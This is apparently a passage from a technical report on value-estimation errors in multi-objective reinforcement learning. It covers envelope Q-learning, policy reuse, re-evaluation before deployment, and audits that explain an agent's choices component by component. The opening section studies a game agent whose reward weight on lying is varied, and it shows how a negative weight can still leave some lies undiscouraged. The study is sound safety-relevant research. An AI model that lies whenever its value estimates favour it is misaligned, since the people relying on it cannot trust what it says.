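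In the main experiment, the agent trained with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on everything else. The researchers then varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and ran 5,000 games at each setting. When the weight on lying was 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and its win rate fell steadily as the weight rose further. With negative weights, the agent rarely lied and its win rate barely changed. The researchers suggest that lying is useful in only a few situations, so an agent that stops lying changes few of its choices, whereas an agent rewarded for lying takes more and more risks.

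They also repeated the test against harder opponents. For each lie weight, the agent first played 19,500 games against the whole league to find the opponents it did worst against. Its win rates were lower against these opponents, but the pattern was similar.

This is good evidence about the agent's behaviour in one game, but Keane and colleagues did not measure errors in the component values. Their convergence proof covers only the weighted sum, and they note that it supports no conclusion about components with a weight of 0, which included the lie component.

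Even a perfectly learned lie value would describe an agent that cares only about winning. Suppose an honest move leads to a long game in which that agent would later tell several lies, while a lie now would end the game quickly:

| Action | Win value | Lie value | Composite value with a lie weight of −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest move | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Lie | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The agent lies because the honest move's value includes future lies that the new weights might prevent. Such cases can't have been common at strongly negative weights, since the agent hardly lied, but they could matter more in another task. The lie reward also counts only successful lies, so a lie that opponents will probably challenge has a low lie value, and the negative weight does little to discourage it.

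### Envelope Q-learning

Another approach is to train one agent for every weighting it might need. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) introduced envelope Q-learning in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*. The network takes the weights w as an extra input, so Q(s,a,w) is the vector of component values for an agent that will keep acting on w. The target is

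target = r + γ Q(s′,a\*,v\*), where a\* and v\* maximise w·Q(s′,a,v)

The maximum is over all actions a and a random sample of weightings v. An earlier method, which the researchers call scalarised Q-learning, searches only over actions and always uses v = w.

The wider search lets the agent reuse what it learned for other weightings. Early in training, for example, the robot's values for driving to the depot at weights of 1 and 0.2 might be 5 and −4, for a total of 4.2. The values it learned for equal weights, 8.1 and −2.71, total 7.56 at weights of 1 and 0.2, so the envelope target uses those instead.

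Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the best composite value for every weighting. Once the values are exact, searching over v makes no difference, because no policy scores higher under w than the best policy for w. The search is therefore useful while the agent is still learning, but later it can only introduce errors.

### The cost of maximising over more estimates

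With four actions and 25 sampled weightings, the target takes the largest of 100 estimates instead of four. The table shows the expected maximum error when all the candidates have the same true value and each error has a standard deviation of 1 point:

| Candidates | Expected maximum error |
| --- | --- |
| 4 actions, 1 weighting | 1.03 |
| 4 actions, 25 weightings, independent errors | 2.51 |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.9 between an action's errors | About 1.6 |
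| The same, with identical errors for each action | 1.03 |

With independent errors and γ = 0.9, the extra weightings would add 1.33 points to every target. However, the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Under the upper bound that Li and colleagues derived for teams of agents, squaring that number raises the bias limit by only 41%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because one network computes the values for all the weightings and similar weights usually produce similar outputs. If the network overestimates an action under one weighting, it probably also overestimates it under neighbouring ones, so the additional candidates add few new chances of a large error. Weightings that are far apart may have less similar errors, but their policies often have lower true values under w, which also reduces the bias.

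Yang and colleagues compared predicted utilities with the best possible ones. In one task, the agent walks down a tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. With 32 sampled weightings, the reported accuracy scores correspond to an average prediction error of about 1.7% for envelope Q-learning and 2.5% for the scalarised method. The envelope agent's predictions became more accurate overall as the number of weightings rose from 1 to 128. Maximisation bias alone would have made them less accurate, but each update also trained the network on more weightings.

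The result was different in their version of Deep Sea Treasure. Both agents behaved almost perfectly, but the envelope agent's predictions had more than three times the relative error of the other agent's. This fits the idea that the extra maximum distorts values without changing behaviour. However, the error measure ignores sign, so it can't show that the values were too high.

Both agents already used double Q-learning. Sampling fewer weightings late in training, when the wider search is less useful, might also help, but this is untested. Another option is to use twin critics, as in the TD3 version of PD-MORL.

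Recent measurements are scarce. El Mabsout and colleagues measured value errors in 2025 but did not test changing weights. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), which uses envelope Q-learning to manage communication networks, identifies a different weakness, which is that a single agent has to explore every combination of states, actions and weights and so covers many of them poorly. Its value estimates are likely to be least reliable for the weightings it has rarely trained on.

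### Generalised policy improvement

An agent can also store several trained policies and draw on all of them when the weights change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) call this generalised policy improvement in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Successor features are essentially the component values of a fixed policy. When the agent receives new weights w, it makes each decision in two steps:

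1. It calculates the composite value of every action under every stored policy, using w. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) calls this generalised policy evaluation.
2. It takes the action with the highest value across all the policies.

With exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. It can be better than all of them, because it can follow one policy's advice in one state and another's in the next. Suppose instead that every composite value may be wrong by up to ε. The new policy π then satisfies

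Q^π(s,a) ≥ max_i Q^i(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

where Q^i is the true value of stored policy i under the new weights. The limit on the error also depends on those weights. If each of two component values is within 0.1 of the truth, ε is 0.2 when both weights are 1, and the possible loss at γ = 0.9 is 4 points. Raising one weight to 5 increases ε to 0.6 and the possible loss to 12 points.

A second bound compares the new policy with the best possible one for w. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights w_i, the loss is at most

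(2/(1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min_i ‖w − w_i‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the reward vector for a single step. The loss is therefore small if the agent has trained on similar weights and its values are accurate. The bound can be very loose, though. For the robot in the warehouse, which has one stored policy, it allows a loss of 172 points even with exact values, when the actual loss from using the courier is 0.28.

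Neither bound grows with the number of policies, but ε has to cover the error of the worst estimate among them. Twenty-five policies with four actions each would again give 100 candidates for the maximum. The resulting overestimation need not spread through bootstrapping, because an agent can learn each stored policy's values using that policy's own next action. Envelope Q-learning, by contrast, uses the larger maximum in its training target.

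Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task with three types of object, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 settings of the rewards, its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. These experiments show that combining policies can work well, but they measured returns and not how much the values were overestimated.

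### Re-evaluating policies before offering them

When the weights are not fixed in advance, a decision maker may choose from a set of policies with different trade-offs. Hayes and colleagues warn against presenting the learned value vectors at this stage. An error in the vectors can hide the best policy, and the selected policy may perform worse than its vector indicates. They recommend extracting the policies and evaluating each one separately and thoroughly before the decision maker selects one.

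The decision maker picks the policy with the best of several noisy estimates, so the selected policy will tend to perform worse than its estimate. Estimating each policy's value by running it avoids errors in the learned values, but an average over a few runs is still noisy. In a water-reservoir example, Hayes and colleagues train by sampling 50 policies at a time and running each one 10 times. If 50 policies were equally good, the highest of their 10-run averages would be too high by about 0.71 standard deviations of a single run's return. The selected policy therefore needs to be evaluated again on new runs.

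The following procedure puts their advice into practice:

1. **Freeze each policy.** Save the network, the weights and the rule for choosing actions, and switch off exploration unless the deployed agent will explore. An agent that takes weights as an input has a different policy for each weighting. A combination of stored policies also needs its own test, because the maximum of their values is generally not the value of any one policy.
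2. **Run it under realistic conditions.** Start from the situations expected in use, and record the return for each component in every episode, using the original discount factor. If real trials would be dangerous, use a simulator or close supervision.
3. **Run enough episodes.** If a component's return has a standard deviation of 5 points, 400 episodes give an average with a standard error of 0.25. Rare events need a separate check, since a policy with no crashes in 300 episodes could still have a crash rate of about 1%.
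4. **Compare the averages with the learned values.** Do this for each component separately, over the same starting states and actions.
5. **Offer the measured results.** Show each policy's average returns with their uncertainty, and don't discard a policy because of a difference that could be noise. If the outcome of each single episode matters, show the spread of outcomes as well.
6. **Test the selected policy again.** Use new episodes, and report these results as the expected performance.

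If the decision maker's linear weights change later, the measured averages of the frozen policies remain valid, and only their weighted sums need recalculating. But if the operator gives the new weights to the agent, as in *Strategy Masking*, the agent may act differently and needs a new evaluation. Keane and colleagues did this by running 5,000 games for each lie weight, enough to keep the standard error of a win rate at or below 0.7 percentage points. Recording the discounted number of successful lies in the same games would also have shown how accurate the lie values were.

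## Measuring which component drives the agent's choices

An audit has to measure both how wrong each component's value estimate is and how much each component affects what the agent does. Both measurements are needed because an overestimate can leave every choice unchanged, and a component can decide a choice even when its estimate is perfectly accurate.

### An audit in five steps

This procedure assumes a linear objective and a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

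1. Sample states from the agent's own episodes and from its stored experience. In each state, force the greedy action, then follow the greedy policy to the end of the episode. Do the same for the nearest rival, the action with the second-highest composite value.
2. Record the discounted return of every component, average it over the runs, and subtract it from the agent's estimate. The result is the error e_k for component k.
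3. Compute the difference in weighted error between the chosen action a and the rival b, D = Σ w_k[e_k(a) − e_k(b)]. If D is larger than a's estimated lead over b, the rival is really the better action.
4. Remove one component at a time from the composite value and see whether the greedy action changes.
5. Repeat all this with agents trained from other random seeds, and at several stages of training.

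The first two steps extend a check that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* for agents with a single reward. They ran episodes with the current policy, compared the estimated value with the return at every state and action visited, and reported the average error and its standard deviation, which shows how uneven the errors are. On Ant, soft actor-critic with 20 updates per step of experience had very uneven errors and learned poorly. Their own method, which takes the lower estimate from two critics drawn at random from ten, had small, nearly uniform negative errors and learned much faster.

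Dividing each error by the size of the average return makes it possible to compare early and late training. This works badly for a single component whose average return is close to zero, such as the crash penalty of an agent that rarely crashes. For such a component, dividing the weighted error by the action gap is more useful.

Their check covers only actions that the policy takes, so step 1 also forces the rival action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* compared predicted probabilities of future events in a small taxi game with exact values. For dropping off the passenger, the mean squared error was tiny for both chosen and rejected actions, but the largest error was 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for rejected ones. If there are only a few actions, testing them all is worthwhile because the agent may have badly underrated one that ranks third or fourth.

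Step 5 guards against relying on a single measurement that happens to look good by chance. Li and colleagues, studying teams of agents, plotted the estimate minus the return throughout training and found that QMIX, a standard method, built up a substantial positive error over time.

An agent trained only on the total reward has no component values to audit. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes using a language model to identify the components in the reward function's code and rewrite the function to return them separately. Before using this split, an auditor should check that the components add up to the original reward on recorded transitions.

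### Explaining one choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced two ways to explain why an agent prefers action a to action b. The reward difference explanation (RDX) is the list of differences between their component values:

Δ_k = Q_k(s,a) − Q_k(s,b)

If the weights are not all 1, each difference has to be multiplied by its weight. A positive difference is a reason for choosing a, and a negative one is a reason against it.

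With many components the list gets long, so the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens it to two sets. The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is more than d, the total size of the negative differences. Adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until the sum passes d gives this set. The negative set, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is more than the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. It shows why every member of MSX⁺ is necessary.

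Suppose the delivery robot now has five components, all with a weight of 1, and chooses the road over the ramp. The last column comes from running both actions many times:

| Component | Road, estimate | Ramp, estimate | Estimated difference (RDX) | Measured difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 9 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Energy | −1.9 | −4 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Crash | −0.5 | −2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
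| Noise near houses | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Tyre wear | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.9 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The negative differences add up to d = 3.2. Energy alone gives 2.1, which is less than d, but energy and crash together give 3.6, so they form MSX⁺. Leaving out crash, the smaller of the two, gives v = 2.1. Noise alone gives 2.2, which exceeds v, so it forms MSX⁻. The robot takes the road because the road saves energy and seems safer, and it needs both reasons to outweigh the noise.

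The explanation is faithful to the robot's estimates, but the choice is wrong. The crash penalty on the road is actually −1.5, so the robot overestimates that value by 1 point. Its other estimates are correct, so D equals 1. This exceeds the road's estimated lead of 0.6, so the ramp is better by 0.4.

Removing components one at a time shows which ones the robot's choice depends on. Without energy, the road's lead falls from 0.6 to −1.5, and without crash it falls to −0.9, so either removal switches the robot to the ramp. Removing delivery, noise or tyre wear does not change its choice. Energy and crash are both decisive, but only the crash value is wrong, so an auditor who treated every decisive component as suspect would waste time on the energy value.

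Detecting such a small reversal takes many runs. If a single run's total return has a standard deviation of 5 points, getting the standard error of the difference down to 0.1 takes 5,000 independent runs of each action. Using the same random events for both actions, where the simulator allows it, usually reduces the number of runs needed.

The differences in an RDX must add up to the difference between the totals, so summing them is a quick way to catch mistakes. An example in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) fails this check. A robot picks up objects by colour and shape, and its chosen target has a total of 1.073, against 1.003 for another candidate. The component values give differences of −0.02 for colour and +0.09 for shape, but the printed explanation has −0.09 for shape, which would make the chosen target worse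 on both components. Lu and colleagues passed these figures to a language model that answered users' questions, so the error could have led to a fluent but false explanation.

### Influence when actions are continuous

A robot that sets its motors to any value within a range has no nearest rival to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduced a metric called influence. Ideally it would be the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy for a reward without component k. Since that would mean training a new agent for each component, they compare a single small step of policy improvement with and without the component:

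I_k(s) = λ‖∇_a Q(s,ā) − ∇_a Q_¬k(s,ā)‖

Here ā is the action the policy selects, Q is the composite value, Q_¬k is the composite value without component k, and λ is the step size. The gradient ∇_a gives the direction of action change in which a value rises fastest, and how steeply it rises. A component's fractional influence is its influence divided by the sum of all components' influences.

The formula simplifies. Q and Q_¬k differ only by w_kQ_k, so

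I_k(s) = λ|w_k| ‖∇_a Q_k(s,ā)‖

A component's influence is how steeply its weighted value changes with the action, measured at the chosen action. The size of the value does not matter. A component whose value is large but nearly the same for every action therefore has little influence, because the agent gets most of that value whatever it does.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses its speed a. The delivery value is 3a, the energy value is −a², and a component for staying upright has a value of 100 − 0.1a. At a speed of 1, the slopes are 3, −2 and −0.1. The upright component makes up nearly all of the composite value but has only 2% of the influence on speed, measured by the size of the slopes. Removing it would raise the best speed from 1.45 to 1.5.

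At any peak of the composite value inside the permitted range, the weighted slopes must cancel, so no component can have more than half of the influence. In the same example, the slopes at the best speed, 1.45, are 3, −2.9 and −0.1, which add up to zero, and the fractional influences are 50%, 48% and 2%. With only two components, each would have exactly half, even if one mattered much more. Influence also measures only the effect of small changes in the action. If a slightly sharper turn would take a car over an edge, but the crash value is flat up to that point, the crash component has no influence at the current steering angle. Recomputing the best action without the component avoids both problems but requires a search over actions.

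### Three faults in two simulated tasks

MacGlashan and colleagues used component values to diagnose three problems. A landing estimate stopped tracking the return, a crash estimate rose above zero, and a walking robot stood still. Only the crash estimate involved overestimation in the sense used earlier in this report.

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, most components' estimates closely matched their returns when plotted over an episode. The landing estimate, however, went flat after touchdown, during the wait for the reward, which an earlier section described. To test whether the agent lacked information, two new models were fitted to the landing returns observed in 2,000 episodes from the trained policy. One model had an extra input, the number of steps since the craft's velocities had all dropped below 0.001, divided by 40. On 200 new successful landings, the correlation between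 estimate and return over the last 25 steps was 0.52 without this input and 0.996 with it.

These models learned from observed returns, without bootstrapping or taking a maximum, so maximisation bias cannot explain the failure. A flat estimate is too high at the start of the wait and too low at the end, so twin critics would have been the wrong remedy.

Flat estimates can have another cause. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied language models that receive one reward, for a correct final answer. They stopped answers partway, sampled several continuations from each point and used the share that succeeded as the reference value. This share often jumped between neighbouring steps of the reasoning while the critic's estimate barely moved, even though the critic could tell good answers from bad ones overall. Part of the explanation is that every point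 in an answer has the same training target, the final result R. For estimates v_t with mean v̄, the average squared error is

(v̄ − R)² + the variance of v_t within the answer

so training directly penalises any variation along the way. Applying the training loss at only a few well-separated points reduced the critic's error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the answer, and by 11% and 21% at later points. A component that pays out only at the end of an episode, such as a delivery reward, could have the same problem if its critic learns from whole-episode returns. An audit should therefore compare how estimates and returns change from state to state, since a flat estimate can have an average error of zero.

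**The crash estimate.** An auditor can spot a positive crash estimate without running the policy. To keep the estimate negative, MacGlashan and colleagues applied two sign constraints. The first cuts off the training target at zero:

target_crash = min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′,a′))

The second adds a training penalty that grows with any positive estimate. The constraints don't rule out every overestimate. If the true value is −40, an estimate of −1 is badly wrong but still satisfies them.

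The constraints did not improve the policy in Lunar Lander, but limiting the range of a value can matter more in other tasks. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained language models on mathematical problems with a reward of 0 or 1. An ordinary critic produced values outside that range, and training became unstable. Bounding the critic's output between 0 and 1 made training stable. The outcomes may differ because the language model's critic had only one value to learn, so its errors directly affected the policy, whereas the crash value in Lunar Lander was one of nine components.

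Early in training on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, an obstacle course, the penalty for falling over had far more influence on the agent's choices than the reward for forward progress. The estimated value of forward progress was close to zero, but so was its return, so the estimates were about right for a robot that hardly moved. The problem was exploration. An untrained robot falls much more often than it walks, so it learned to avoid falling by standing still before it could discover that walking earns reward.

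The researchers remedied this with weight scheduling. They started the weight of the failure penalty at about 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training, so the robot finished with its original objective. Over ten training runs, the robot made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than with a constant weight.

Designers should check the published formula before using it. After a warm-up period, it sets the weight to tanh(β(t − τ)), where t is the number of training updates, β = 0.0004 and τ = 100. The weight would reach 0.96 after 5,000 updates, but according to the accompanying text, it approaches 1 after about a million. Increasing the weight linearly from 0.01 to 1 over the intended period would be easier to get right, although this is untested.

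### Removing behaviours or several components at once

Removing a component from the stored values shows whether that component drives the agent's current choice. Finding out what the agent would have learned without it requires retraining.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, use retraining to find out which behaviours serve which objective. They record episodes from a trained multi-objective agent, cut them into short segments and group similar segments into clusters. They then train one imitation of the agent on all the data and others with one cluster left out. In a two-legged running task with equal weights on speed and energy saving, leaving out a cluster of small, slow hops raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy return by 15%. (The paper's discussion has these two effects the wrong way round, but its results table and its description of the hops agree.)

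This method measures how behaviour affects real returns, so it doesn't depend on the agent's value estimates. But it needs a new policy for each cluster, and the results describe the imitation rather than the original agent. In the running task, the imitation's speed return was already about 10% below the original agent's before Rajapakse and colleagues left anything out.

Removing components one at a time can also miss a joint effect. Suppose action a trails b by 2 points on progress but leads by 3 on the crash penalty and by 3 on a penalty for tilting. The agent chooses a and would still do so if either penalty were removed, but it would choose b if both were removed. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) suggests sampling random subsets of the objectives and estimating how well the agent would perform with each, which can reveal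 such joint effects. For a single choice based on stored values, sampling is unnecessary unless there are many components, since eight components have only 256 subsets and all of them can be checked.

### Misleading results

A component may dominate for good reason. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted each component's influence during one walk in Bipedal Walker Hardcore. As a designer would want, the failure penalty had the most influence from when the robot was about to fall into a pit until it had steadied itself, and forward progress had the most before and after.

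The shaping rewards in Lunar Lander, small extra rewards that guide the craft towards a slow, upright descent, are harder to judge. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these made up nearly the whole explanation for the agent's choices, even close to the landing pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. This could happen even if the agent's value estimates were perfectly accurate. It raises a question about the reward design, which is whether the agent would still land well if the shaping rewards conflicted with the real goal.

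The removal test can mislead when the total is accurate only because component errors cancel. If the crash value is 2 points too high and the fuel value is 2 points too low for the same action, removing fuel leaves the total 2 points too high. An auditor should check the component errors from step 2 before interpreting a removal.

A good fit to the training targets does not show that the critic's estimates are accurate. Explained variance measures the share of the variation in a target that the critic predicts. Qi and colleagues found that it quickly approached 1, a perfect score, while training was still unstable. The targets were easy to predict because they partly consisted of the critic's own earlier estimates. Explained variance became a meaningful check when it was measured against the observed rewards instead.

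The returns used to check value estimates must come from the policy that those estimates describe. Sarsa's values include the effects of exploratory mistakes, so the test runs need the same amount of exploration. Soft actor-critic's composite value includes its bonus for acting randomly, which the auditor must either add to the returns or leave out of the estimate. With the own-best rule, comparing component values with the returns of the agent's actual policy reveals the sum-of-maxima error, but a large difference doesn't mean the component was badly learned.

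Help from people creates a similar mismatch. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined successful episodes in which a person corrected a robot. In the stretches of poor behaviour, an existing training method overestimated the return on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. The person's help contributed to those returns, so the overestimate of what the robot could achieve alone may have been even larger.

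### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All actions too high by a similar amount | Shared overestimation, often harmless with a linear objective | Check actions that end the task, and any thresholds |
| Chosen actions too high, rivals about right | Maximisation bias | Value the chosen actions with a separately trained critic |
| Agent waits or bumps into walls, and the total exceeds any possible return | Sum-of-maxima error | Find where the code picks the next action |
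| Penalty component has a positive value | Overestimation spread by bootstrapping | Constrain the sign, then measure the error for the chosen action and its rival |
| Estimate stays flat while returns change | Missing input, or a critic that smooths over differences | Fit observed returns with and without an extra input |
| Estimates match returns, but the agent does very little | A penalty that discourages exploration | Plot influence early in training, then lower that penalty's weight at first |
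| Total accurate, components wrong in opposite directions | Errors that cancel | Repeat the audit with the other weights the agent may have to use |
| Total too low, and the agent rarely tries anything new | Too much pessimism from twin critics | Check whether the code takes the minimum per component, then try a smaller β |
| Accurate for chosen actions, wrong for rejected ones | Too little data on the rejected actions | Force those actions in a simulator and retrain on the results |
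| Errors vary widely between seeds | Noisy training or rare events | Add seeds, and count how often each rare reward appears in the data |
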